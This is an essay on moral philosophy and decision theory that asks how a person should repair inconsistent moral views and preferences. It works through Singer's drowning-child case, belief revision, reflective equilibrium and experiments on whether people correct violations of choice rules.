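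Smith also thinks that people's beliefs about this improved set can affect what they want now. In *Ethics and the A Priori* (Smith 2004), he argues that coherence requires people to want whatever they believe they would want if their desires were maximally coherent. If Ana believed that she would want to give the $5,000 if her desires were maximally coherent, but had no desire to give it, her attitudes would be incoherent in a further way. Acquiring the desire would remove that incoherence.

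Hills doubts that reason requires people to unify their desires. Someone might like greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. If this person generalized to a love of dogs, the new desire would cover breeds they had never encountered, including Scottish terriers, which they might otherwise have disliked. Many people would generalize, but Hills thinks it is not irrational to decline, just as reason did not require Europeans who had seen only white swans to conclude that all swans are white.

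The objection is convincing for likings, which need no justification, but less convincing for moral principles, because we can criticize a person who can't say why one child matters and another does not. Smith now says that only some desires for ends are subject to this pressure towards unity.

Two people can each have unified desires and still want quite different things, so Smith required more than unity. He argued that part of being fully rational is arriving at the desires that all other fully rational people would share. Otherwise, he thought, people's idealized desires would depend on what they happened to want at the start, which is too arbitrary to justify anything. He was hopeful that fully rational people's desires would converge, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled some disputes that once looked hopeless.

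Tastes are a difficulty, since no amount of deliberation will make everyone prefer chocolate to vanilla. Smith responds by counting a person's tastes among their circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to visit a bar with good wine.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) admires this solution but thinks it leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved. People don't treat all their preferences as tastes. Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also wants not to be cruel, and he wants this even for a situation in which he would want to be cruel. Gibbard calls preferences of the second kind ideals. For full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are ideals, and then on the ideals themselves. Some people want to dress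 fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. It is hard to see what fact or step of reasoning would bring them to agree.

Sobel also questions the historical evidence, because much past agreement came from bad arguments, religious authority or the weak position of anyone who might have objected. Agreement among people who share a moral vocabulary and education is also poor evidence, since argument may only have shown them what they already agreed on. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, a lack of agreement among rational beings would mean he had no reason to avoid pain, a conclusion he finds hard to take seriously.

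Smith has since concluded that his argument for convergence fails. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names are plainly based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and brings his own beliefs and desires into balance, but only Shinger ends up a utilitarian. Smith cannot show that either of them started from premises that were not credible, because he could identify the credible premises only by assuming which desires ideal reasoners share, which is what he was trying to establish.

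Smith now defends a narrower convergence, in which ideal agents must share two desires but may differ in their others. He argues that an ideal agent reliably does what they have most reason to do, and that conflicts with other people, or with the agent's own later desires, can prevent this. Ideal agents must therefore want everyone to have the capacities to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. Smith supports these two ends with an argument about agency, but he still makes having them part of being ideal. He therefore gets convergence by giving up the neutrality about ends that most subjectivists want from an idealization.

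### Whether an ideal must rank everything

Rawls requires a person to rank any two plans of life or judge them equal. Economists call this completeness, and *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes it, along with transitivity, as a standard condition of rationality. Suppose the candidate for the professorship could also run a small theatre, and she prefers neither job to the other. She does not judge them exactly equal, because then another $500 on the professor's salary would decide the matter, and it does not. She may know a good deal about both jobs and have made no mistake.

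Completeness and transitivity can also be in tension. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* points out that completeness leads people to form preferences easily, while transitivity stops them from forming preferences that would produce an inconsistent pattern. The coffee drinker could avoid her cycle by not ranking cups she cannot tell apart, which would leave only her preference for three lumps over one.

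Gustafsson also uses a money pump to defend completeness. A simple version could use the two jobs. The candidate has an offer of the professorship at $5,500 and exchanges it for the theatre job, since she prefers neither. She then exchanges the theatre job for the professorship at $5,000, again without going against any preference, and ends up with $500 a year less than she was first offered for the same job.

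*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Elliott Thornley's reply that she can protect herself by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the professorship at $5,500, she would not take it at $5,000. Petersen has since developed this idea into a general rule and shown that people who follow it are safe from money pumps even if their preferences are incomplete.

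Someone who follows the rule has to take past offers into account, which Gustafsson's argument does not allow. But the rule is much less demanding for this candidate than a resolution to refuse every offer would be for someone with cyclic preferences. She only has to keep the theatre job rather than take a professorship she does not prefer to it, whereas the person with cyclic preferences would have to refuse something they preferred to what they had.

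Whether preferences may be incomplete is still debated, and *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues against it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that one could fill the gaps to get a complete and coherent ranking without reversing any existing preference. This weaker requirement seems enough for a theory of informed preferences. If a well-informed and careful person still ranks neither job above the other, the theory can say that neither would be better for her.

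An idealization may also fail to give one answer because it permits several versions of the same person, each with settled preferences. This is a form of rational underdetermination, in which the facts and the requirements of good reasoning leave more than one outcome open. Overton (1996), reviewing an article in which Smith set out his view of unity, observes that one set of desires can be more unified than another without a person being rationally required to switch to it, because many other sets might serve equally well. Smith's answer was that people should look for the set on which all rational people would converge, but he no longer has an argument that such a set exists.

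Ana's desire to help people could become more unified in more than one way. One idealized Ana might adopt a general desire to relieve suffering and give the $5,000. Another might adopt a general desire to help people she meets, decide that distance matters after all, and keep the money. Both could know every fact about the charity, have consistent beliefs and transitive preferences, and want the means to their ends. A theorist could count as Ana's informed preferences only those that all acceptable versions of her share, but then she would have no informed preference about what to do with the $5,000.

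## Why an inconsistency does not show which view is mistaken

These two idealized Anas respond to the same consistency correction in opposite ways. Ana had no such choice when her friend corrected her earlier about whether the charity works. The table compares the two corrections.

| | Factual correction | Consistency correction |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong beforehand | Ana believes that the charity is useless, which is false | Ana holds three views that cannot all be true |
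| What the friend supplies | Evidence that the charity saves lives | An argument that the views conflict |
| What settles the right answer | Whether the charity does save lives | Nothing in the friend's argument |
| What Ana must do next | Give up the false belief, along with whatever rested only on it | Choose a repair |

An inconsistency among factual beliefs also leaves open which one is false, so this is not simply a difference between facts and morality. If one witness puts a suspect in Leeds at noon and another puts him in Bristol, a detective knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. But the detective has a way to find out. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains that truths about the world fit together, so a false story will probably conflict sooner or later with something the detective can establish independently, such as a stamped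 train ticket. If two stories are equally coherent, the detective can use a source already known to be reliable to choose between them. Queloz doubts that truths about values fit together in this way, so it is less clear how Ana could find out which view is mistaken.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Any two of Ana's views entail that the third is false:

- If she ought to save the child in the pond, and no difference between the cases matters, then she ought to give the $5,000.
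- If she ought to save the child in the pond, but may keep the $5,000, then some difference between the cases matters.
- If no difference matters, and she may keep the $5,000, then she may keep her watch and leave the child in the pond.

All three arguments are valid, and Ana accepted the premises of each before her friend spoke. The friend happened to present the first.

If Ana accepts the argument's conclusion, she gives up $5,000 now and probably more later, because the same argument will apply when she has saved another $5,000. Singer wrote in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that if people acted on his principle, "our lives, our society, and our world would be fundamentally changed". If Ana says that one gift is her fair share, she has to consider whether she could walk past a second drowning child the day after ruining her watch to save the first.

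The second repair is to find a difference between the cases that matters. Few people defend distance, the obvious candidate, when they consider it alone. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that he knew of no one who had disputed his claim that distance as such makes no moral difference. He allowed that distance can make help less certain to reach the right person, which can affect what someone ought to do. Ana could test her own view by imagining that she could save a child drowning on the other side of the world by pressing a button that would ruin her watch. If she thinks she must press it, her belief that she could keep her savings did not depend on distance.

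She might instead say that she is the only person at the pond, whereas millions of people could give to the charity. This difference is more promising, but it has a problem too. If ten other people with expensive watches were standing around the pond doing nothing, she would have to say that it was acceptable for her to leave the child to drown as well.

The third repair is to deny that she has a duty to the child in the pond, though she could still call it admirable to wade in. But she would then have to accept that a passer-by who let the child drown to protect a watch did nothing wrong, and she is surer that this is false than of anything else in the argument.

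Ana cannot avoid the choice by suspending judgment about just one of her views, because the other two entail that it is false. To leave the question open, she has to suspend judgment about at least two. Meanwhile the $5,000 stays in her account, so she is acting as if the third view were true.

### Where the confidence should come from

People hold most views with some degree of confidence, so a repair can be a matter of becoming less sure. Suppose Ana's confidence is 0.9 that she ought to save the child in the pond, 0.8 that no difference between the cases matters, and 0.7 that she may keep the $5,000. At most two of these claims can be true, so the number of true claims she should expect cannot be more than 2. That expected number is simply the sum of her three degrees of confidence:

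*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ ≤ 2

Ana's add up to 2.4, so at least 0.4 must go. The table shows five ways to remove exactly that much.

| | Duty at the pond | No difference matters | May keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Take it all from the third view | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Take it all from the second | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Take it all from the first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
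| Shrink each confidence by the same proportion | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Increase each doubt by the same proportion | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Every row after the first satisfies the inequality, so logic gives no reason to prefer one of those rows to another. The last two rules both look impartial, yet under one Ana still thinks it is probably permissible to keep the money, and under the other she is evenly divided. When she shrinks each confidence by the same proportion, she still thinks each view is more likely true than false. This is consistent, just as three equally good finalists competing for two medals each have a two-thirds chance of winning one, though they cannot all win.

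The factual correction was different because the evidence about the charity should have made Ana less confident that the charity was useless. How much less confident she should have become depended on how likely she would have been to see such evidence if the charity were useless.

The inconsistency doesn't imply that she should take the 0.4 from the view she is least sure of, the one about her savings, though that may be good advice. Her 0.9 about the pond might be an immediate reaction she has never examined, while her 0.7 about her savings might be what remains after years of argument with charitable friends.

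### Which beliefs give way

Theorists of belief revision study how a person should change their beliefs when they add one or give one up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the AGM model as the dominant theory. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. For Ana, the method starts by listing the largest sets of her views that contain no contradiction, which are the three possible pairs. A "selection function" then picks the best pair, or several if they are equally good. When it picks several, she keeps only the views they all share. If she thinks all three pairs are equally good, she keeps none of her views, since no view belongs to every pair.

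The model requires a selection function but does not determine which one to use. Gärdenfors proposed that the function should reflect entrenchment, which is how useful a belief is in inquiry or deliberation. A person should give up the least entrenched beliefs first. For instance, a scientist should usually keep a well-supported law of nature and give up a single report that conflicts with it.

The comparison with science does not show which of her views Ana should give up. Her principle about distance resembles a scientific law because it covers a great many cases, which is a reason to keep it. But someone could equally compare her judgment about the pond to a careful observation, and scientists do give up proposed laws that conflict with careful observations.

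The encyclopedia also gives an example in which two people, Abe and Bob, have the same beliefs but revise them differently. Both believe the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

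Abe and Bob must both give up their belief about the party, but even a factual correction can therefore leave some choice about what else to change. Other inconsistencies have one obvious repair. Suppose a diner orders dishes costing $12, $15 and $18, and adds them up to $55. The diner could restore consistency by deciding that the first dish cost $22, but nobody would do this. The diner believed the total only because the prices seemed to add up to it, and they don't, so nothing supports the total any longer.

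When Ana's view about her savings rested only on her belief that the charity was useless, she would have automatically given up the view if she lost that belief. She now holds each of her three views independently, so she doesn't automatically give up any of them.

Even when it is obvious how to resolve a moral inconsistency, the inconsistency itself does not show which view is mistaken. Ana might say that nobody should ever lie, and then remember that last month she lied to her sister to keep a birthday party secret, which she thinks was fine. The rule and her judgment about that lie are inconsistent in the same way whichever one she gives up. She will almost certainly qualify the rule, but only because she is much surer that the lie was fine than she is of a rule she stated without thinking.

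For a similar reason, belief revision theory can describe Ana's options without showing which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory's focus as "consistency rather than truthfulness". The AGM model of belief revision grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in systems of norms, where someone has to decide which of two conflicting norms to set aside. But people who apply the model to norms have found that it needs extensive changes.

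### How the order of questions can choose the repair

In the standard AGM model, a person always accepts the newest claim and gives up older beliefs where needed to stay consistent. Other versions let a person reject a new claim that conflicts with beliefs they regard as fixed. In either case, the order in which a friend raises Ana's three views can affect which ones she keeps.

Suppose Ana has not thought about any of the three claims before. Her friend raises them one at a time, and each seems right to her when she considers it alone. She keeps the claims she has already accepted and rejects a later one if it conflicts with them.

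| First | Second | Third | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | No difference | Savings | She gives the money |
| Pond | Savings | No difference | She decides that some difference matters |
| No difference | Savings | Pond | She denies the duty to the nearby child |

The logic and the facts are the same in every row. If Ana instead followed the standard model, she would keep the last view and have to give up one of the first two. A friend who wanted a particular result could get it by choosing the order, without telling her anything false.

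Experiments suggest that the order in which people consider scenarios influences their moral judgments, even among experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected the verdicts of all three groups about equally. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

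In two scenarios, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it, which would explain why many people accept the switch and reject the push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) explain that the order of the scenarios affected whether people judged the two alike. They expected people to adjust their principles to match these judgments, and found this effect among philosophers for the doctrine of double effect. However, the effects on principles varied considerably by principle and group, so they are weaker evidence than the effects on verdicts.

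Ana might sensibly go through the questions again in a different order. If she reaches a different repair, she will know that the order influenced her, but this check may not be enough to protect her. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions and descriptions of the scenario. The delay did not reduce the effects of order.

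### Whether rationality favours one repair

A requirement of rationality could also settle the matter if it determined which view Ana should drop. Philosophers disagree about how to state such requirements, for example in the simple case of someone who thinks she ought to do something but does not intend to do it.

- Narrow scope: if Ana believes that she ought to give the money, then rationality requires her to intend to give it.
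- Wide scope: rationality requires Ana either to intend to give the money or not to believe that she ought to.

Under the narrow reading, Ana must form the intention as long as she holds the belief. Under the wide reading, she can also comply by giving up the belief. John Broome argues that rational requirements generally have wide scope, while Niko Kolodny argues that some have narrow scope.

The narrow reading has awkward consequences if people ought to be rational. Suppose a man believes he ought to poison his neighbour's dog. Rationality would require him to intend to poison it, so he ought to intend to, just because he mistakenly believes he should. *The Normativity of Rationality*, an introduction to the debate, calls this the "detaching problem". The wide reading avoids it, because the man can comply by giving up his belief about the dog.

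A wide requirement would only forbid Ana from holding all three views together, so it would not determine which one she should drop. Narrow requirements would not determine this either. They would require her to drop each view because she accepts the other two, so she would have to give up all three, although giving up one is enough to remove the conflict.

Critics of the wide reading object that it treats all ways of complying as equally good. Suppose Ana has concluded that she ought to give the money, finds that she doesn't want to, and drops the conclusion for that reason alone. This looks like making excuses, but forming the intention to give because of the conclusion does not. In *Why be rational?* (2005), Kolodny explains the pressure people feel to be rational with a "transparency account". He argues that the pressure comes from what they believe about their reasons, not from a separate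 reason to be consistent. If Ana feels pressure to give up her view about her savings, it is because she thinks the pond and the irrelevance of distance give her good reason to.

A defender of the wide reading can accept much of this and reply that the requirement identifies combinations of attitudes to avoid, while other standards apply to how a person gets out of them. Ana's reluctance to part with $5,000 is not evidence that distance matters, so treating it as evidence would be bad reasoning, even if it made her consistent. This reply seems right, but it means that the standards of evidence, not the requirement of consistency, determine which repair she should reject.

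The dispute may matter less to theorists of informed preferences, who start with someone already fully rational. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* discusses Broome's thesis that whether a person is fully rational does not depend on whether the requirements have wide or narrow scope. If Broome is right, both readings allow the same idealized versions of Ana and differ only about how the actual Ana should proceed.

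### Repair by reflective equilibrium

The usual method for making such repairs in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person adjusting general principles and particular judgments to one another, in light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. Another encyclopedia's entry with the same title adds that the person need not favour any type of belief, and revises whatever seems, after thorough reflection, least likely to be true.

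Ana would therefore look for principles that might explain her three views, and test those principles on new cases. Suppose she decides that she must press the button that burns out her watch, and that the ten idle people around the pond do not excuse her from helping. But she thinks that if she found a drowning child every morning for a week, she could stop rescuing them after ruining five watches.

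These answers suggest a principle she had not thought of, that people must make large sacrifices to save lives, but only up to some total. Under this principle, she ought to give this $5,000 if she has given little so far, but perhaps not every later $5,000. She now has a reason to choose one of the original ways of resolving the inconsistency.

Reflective equilibrium can also lead someone to revise a view that was already consistent with their others. Rawls, who made the method famous, called moral philosophy Socratic because people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them, even if the judgments fit those principles perfectly. For example, someone who discovered that they had always given more to charities whose leaflets showed prettier children might be consistent and still want to change.

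But the method doesn't guarantee a single result. Ana could instead have decided to ignore the button, and ended up with an equally stable set of views in which distance matters. Her test cases all produce more of her own opinions, whereas the detective's train ticket exists independently of what the detective thinks. Defenders of the method can reply that a considered judgment about a case is some evidence of what is true, as an observation is. Whether they are right depends partly on whether there is a moral truth.

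### Conflicts that need no repair

It would also help Ana if she did not have to resolve the conflict. In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, Williams argues that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, at least one must be false, so someone who notices the conflict has a reason to be less confident in them. Desires can conflict without any mistake, as with Hills's donor who could afford to give to only one of two charities. If Ana gives her savings away, she may still want her month by the sea and reasonably regret missing it.

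Feldman and Hazlett argue that two inconsistent desires can both be fitting, and that it can be reasonable not to resolve the conflict. This is plausible for Ana's desires, because the sea is worth seeing and the child's life is worth saving, whichever she chooses.

Williams thought the same could be true of obligations. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. Her situation leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

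1. Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both. So Mary ought to do both.
5. If someone ought to do something, they can do it. So it is not the case that Mary ought to do both.

Williams keeps the first three claims and rejects agglomeration, the rule used in the fourth step. He thinks a person in Mary's position believes she ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both. If she goes to the airport, she still has an obligation to the friend at the gym, and she should at least apologize.

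Beirlaen agrees about Mary but thinks giving up agglomeration entirely goes too far. Suppose that the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and that, as a pacifist, he ought not to fight. He plainly ought to do the alternative service, but in standard logics of obligation that conclusion depends on agglomeration. So Beirlaen proposes keeping the rule whenever a person can fulfil both obligations, which means it applies to Smith but not to Mary.

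This doesn't allow Ana to keep all three of her views. Williams was discussing obligations that conflict only because of the facts. If the gym were next to the airport, Mary might keep both promises. He set aside principles that nobody could satisfy in any possible world, such as those of a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in blood sports but ought to go foxhunting. He doubted that such principles raised interesting questions of their own. Ana's case differs from both, because she could fulfill her duties at the pond and to the charity. Her views are inconsistent because the first two entail that she ought to give the money, and the third is that she need not. No change in the world would make both true.

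She could weaken the third view to the claim that she has good reason to keep her savings. This claim is compatible with the other two views and would explain why she might regret losing the money, but it no longer implies that she may keep it. She would have resolved the conflict by deciding, with regret, that she ought to give the money.

### How much of the correction is factual

A consistency correction arguably corrects only one factual mistake, which is that Ana believed, or took for granted, that her three views were compatible. To test this, suppose she has instead known for years that they conflict and has put off thinking about it. Her friend teaches her nothing by pointing out the conflict. Ana still needs to resolve it, but that need does not depend on any false belief about compatibility, so the case supports the thesis.

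If Ana knows what she thinks and has only failed to compare her views, her friend has corrected her on just one matter of fact, whether those views are compatible. She may never have considered that question, in which case she lacked a true belief rather than holding a false one. People also often misjudge what they think. Ana might have assured her friend that she treated every child's life as equally important, and then realized that she had never acted as though she did. In that case, the friend has also helped her correct a false belief about herself.

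A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, will object that this leaves out the most important mistake, which is giving up a true view to become consistent. If Ana's inconsistent views can be true or false, at least one of them is false, and she may reject the wrong one, just as the detective may reject the honest witness and believe the liar. For example, if distance makes no moral difference and she decides that it does, she has given up a true view.

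Williams thought that moral conflicts counted against moral realism, because we drop a belief when it loses to a conflicting one, while an obligation that loses can leave something behind, such as Mary's duty to apologize. Foot replied that conflicting obligations support anti-realism no more than conflicting social engagements do. Mary's two appointments are both real, even though she cannot keep both. Zangwill (1999), in *Dilemmas and Moral Realism*, added that a realist can explain some dilemmas by our ignorance of the right answer. In others, each obligation may carry real weight without being decisive. The regret people feel afterwards can come from a separate desire, so it need not show that there was no right answer.

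These replies are good enough to keep realism open, and if realism is true, Ana is trying to find out which of her views is false, not just deciding which one she is willing to give up. But the friend's remark is still not a factual correction of any of the three views. Like the conflicting testimony in the detective's case, it shows that there is an error among them but gives no evidence about where it is.

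A subjectivist cannot use the realist's answer either. Adding the true moral principles to Ana's ideal information would settle which repair was right, but it would rely on values that the theory was supposed to derive from her attitudes. For a subjectivist, only what Ana already thinks and wants can make one repair better than another, including how firmly she holds each view and how she would respond to new cases. If two idealized versions of her start from all of that and still choose different repairs, the subjectivist has no further fact to show that either is mistaken.

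## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Two idealized versions of Ana can repair the same conflict in opposite ways, so this section looks at what actual people do when someone points out a conflict to them. Most of the careful experiments concern choices between lotteries, not moral views. With lotteries, an experimenter can tell exactly when two choices conflict and can pay people according to what they choose.

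### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave some hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, who was developing what became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A person first chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
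| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. A was certain to make him rich, whereas C and D would both probably pay nothing, so he thought he might as well try for the bigger prize in D. But his own theory forbids this combination of preferences. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. After laying out the prizes by ticket number, Savage switched his preference from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

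Savage had known every prize and probability from the start, so he was correcting only an inconsistency. The table gave him no reason to change D to C rather than A to B, since either change would have made his choices consistent. Allais thought a reasonable person could keep both original choices.

Savage's experience suggests a test that works whichever of them was right. An experimenter can show people the conflict, explain it, and let them choose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a rule-breaking choice as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the rule and the choice imply. This test suits subjectivists because the standard comes from the person, not the theorist.

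Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1974. They gave people choices like Savage's, presented arguments for and against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken Savage's rule broke it again. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 participants and used no real money. Humphrey and Kruse have since obtained much the same result with larger samples and real payments. In their experiments, people read an argument against whatever they had chosen, so those who had followed the rule read Allais's case for breaking it. About as many people gave up the rule as adopted it, so the overall rate of violations hardly changed.

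### Asking people which rules they want

In these experiments the rule came from the experimenter, so someone who rejected it had not necessarily contradicted any view of their own. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw 18 rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves.
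2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken the lotteries from earlier studies in which people often broke the rules.
3. Whenever someone had asked for a rule and then broken it, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned, so asking for a rule had consequences. Six of the rules were ones that economists treat as basic requirements of rational choice. Another six were their opposites. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. If people asked for rules only to please the experimenter or save themselves effort, they should have asked for the opposite rules nearly as often. (The other six rules were meaningless,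 and served to make the pairs of opposites less noticeable.)

About 85 percent of participants wanted each standard rule, and only about 10 percent wanted its opposite. But those who wanted a rule broke it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for those who had not asked for it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The table gives the results for each rule. Independence and branch independence are both versions of the rule that Savage broke.

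| Rule | What it requires | Wanted the rule | Changed choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not form a cycle | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | The same two options always lead to the same choice | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
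| Dominance | One lottery wins if it gives a better chance of exceeding any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change the choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both options share does not change the choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six standard rules | | 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
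| All six opposite rules | | 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The last three columns show percentages of conflicts, not of people, and omit a few cases with other outcomes, such as a changed choice that still broke the rule. When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule by either changing their choices or dropping the rule, they changed their choices 79 percent of the time. For the opposite rules, they changed their choices 36 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard rules can be mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim that all are.

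The row for the opposite rules shows that in a fifth of those conflicts, people changed sensible choices to fit a rule that hardly anyone would defend on reflection. So some of the 47 percent who changed their choices to fit a standard rule may also have been going along with whatever was on the screen.

This worry is greater for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested online with 500 people. Three-quarters of them wanted the rule and a quarter wanted its opposite. Yet when shown a conflict, people changed their choices to fit independence 31 percent of the time and to fit its opposite 31 percent of the time. So for this rule, a revised choice is poor evidence that the original was a mistake.

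The online participants also took a test of whether they would reject a tempting wrong answer and work out the right one. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to bring their choices into line with independence as to drop it (36 percent against 17 percent), whereas those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people changed their choices simply because they reasoned better, we would expect the opposite pattern. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Those who changed their choices may have felt more strongly about the rule, or they may have used it to settle choices they found difficult. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make.

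### A second look at the same rules

The overall figure of 47 percent combines rules on which people behaved very differently. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data to address this and two other problems. First, dominance came up in more lottery choices than most other rules and accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts, so it strongly influenced the total. Second, a person with many conflicts counted many times, as if a different person had made each decision.

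After correcting for these problems as far as the data allowed, Bayle and colleagues still found that people preferred every standard rule to its opposite. But people were reliably more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. This does not show that the other four rules lack this effect. Hardly anybody wanted the opposite of consistency, for example, so there were only seven such conflicts to compare with the 52 involving consistency. People resolved most of those 52 by changing their choices.

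Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone. They designed the lotteries so that each conflict involved its own set of options, which made it clearer which choices a person might want to revise. The main result was replicated, but the effect was much weaker. People who had wanted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations by changing their choices, against 7 percent for the opposite rule. The figures in the original laboratory data were 71 and 17 percent. Most violations in the new experiment therefore remained, even though this is one of the two rules with the best evidence.

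The new participants may not have understood the rules very well. While 78 percent wanted the irrelevant-alternatives rule, 51 percent wanted its opposite, so at least 29 percent asked for both. Some of them had presumably misread one of the rules or were happy to follow any rule.

Misunderstanding might also explain why people left conflicts with dominance, independence and branch independence in place more often than conflicts with the other three rules. The first three all required people to think about mixtures of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may want to follow a complicated rule and still fail to see that they have broken it, even with the rule and their choices in front of them. They also say that people who persist in breaking independence are better understood as rejecting it. These explanations compete, because someone can reject a rule for its implications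 only if they see what it implies. We can't tell which is right from the revision rates alone.

The particular lotteries matter too. In two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who produced a cycle had probably made a careless mistake. People may readily correct such mistakes but be unwilling to give up a cycle they had some reason for, like the coffee drinker's.

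### When breaking a rule makes sense

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment had made the standard rules look too good. It presented them alongside absurd opposites, which make almost any sensible rule look attractive, and it gave no reason someone might want to break them, such as regret. In the following example from their own experiment, the percentages are the chances of four possible outcomes of a single draw.

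| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38 percent chance, so the first is better by the rule of dominance. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and knows that they could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose the second lottery even though they understand that the first dominates it.

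Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment with 237 people in Bonn. It used four of the six rules and left out their opposites. They called the rules "choice assistants", which is more neutral than "decision rules". At the revision stage, everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that followed the rules, and saw all the choices relevant to a rule together. Without those absurd alternatives, support for the rules was much lower, at 83 percent for dominance, 68 percent for transitivity, 54 percent for consistency and 40 percent for branch independence.

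A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up both wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if they ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. With 237 people and four rules, there were 948 cases. In 59 percent the person never broke the rule, and in 16 percent the behaviour was hard to interpret. Of the remaining quarter, about 70 percent were intentional violations and 30 percent were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

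These results seem to reverse the earlier ones partly because the experimenters counted different groups of people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the rule. When they left those people out, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13 percent for dominance, 43 percent for transitivity, 45 percent for consistency and 63 percent for branch independence.

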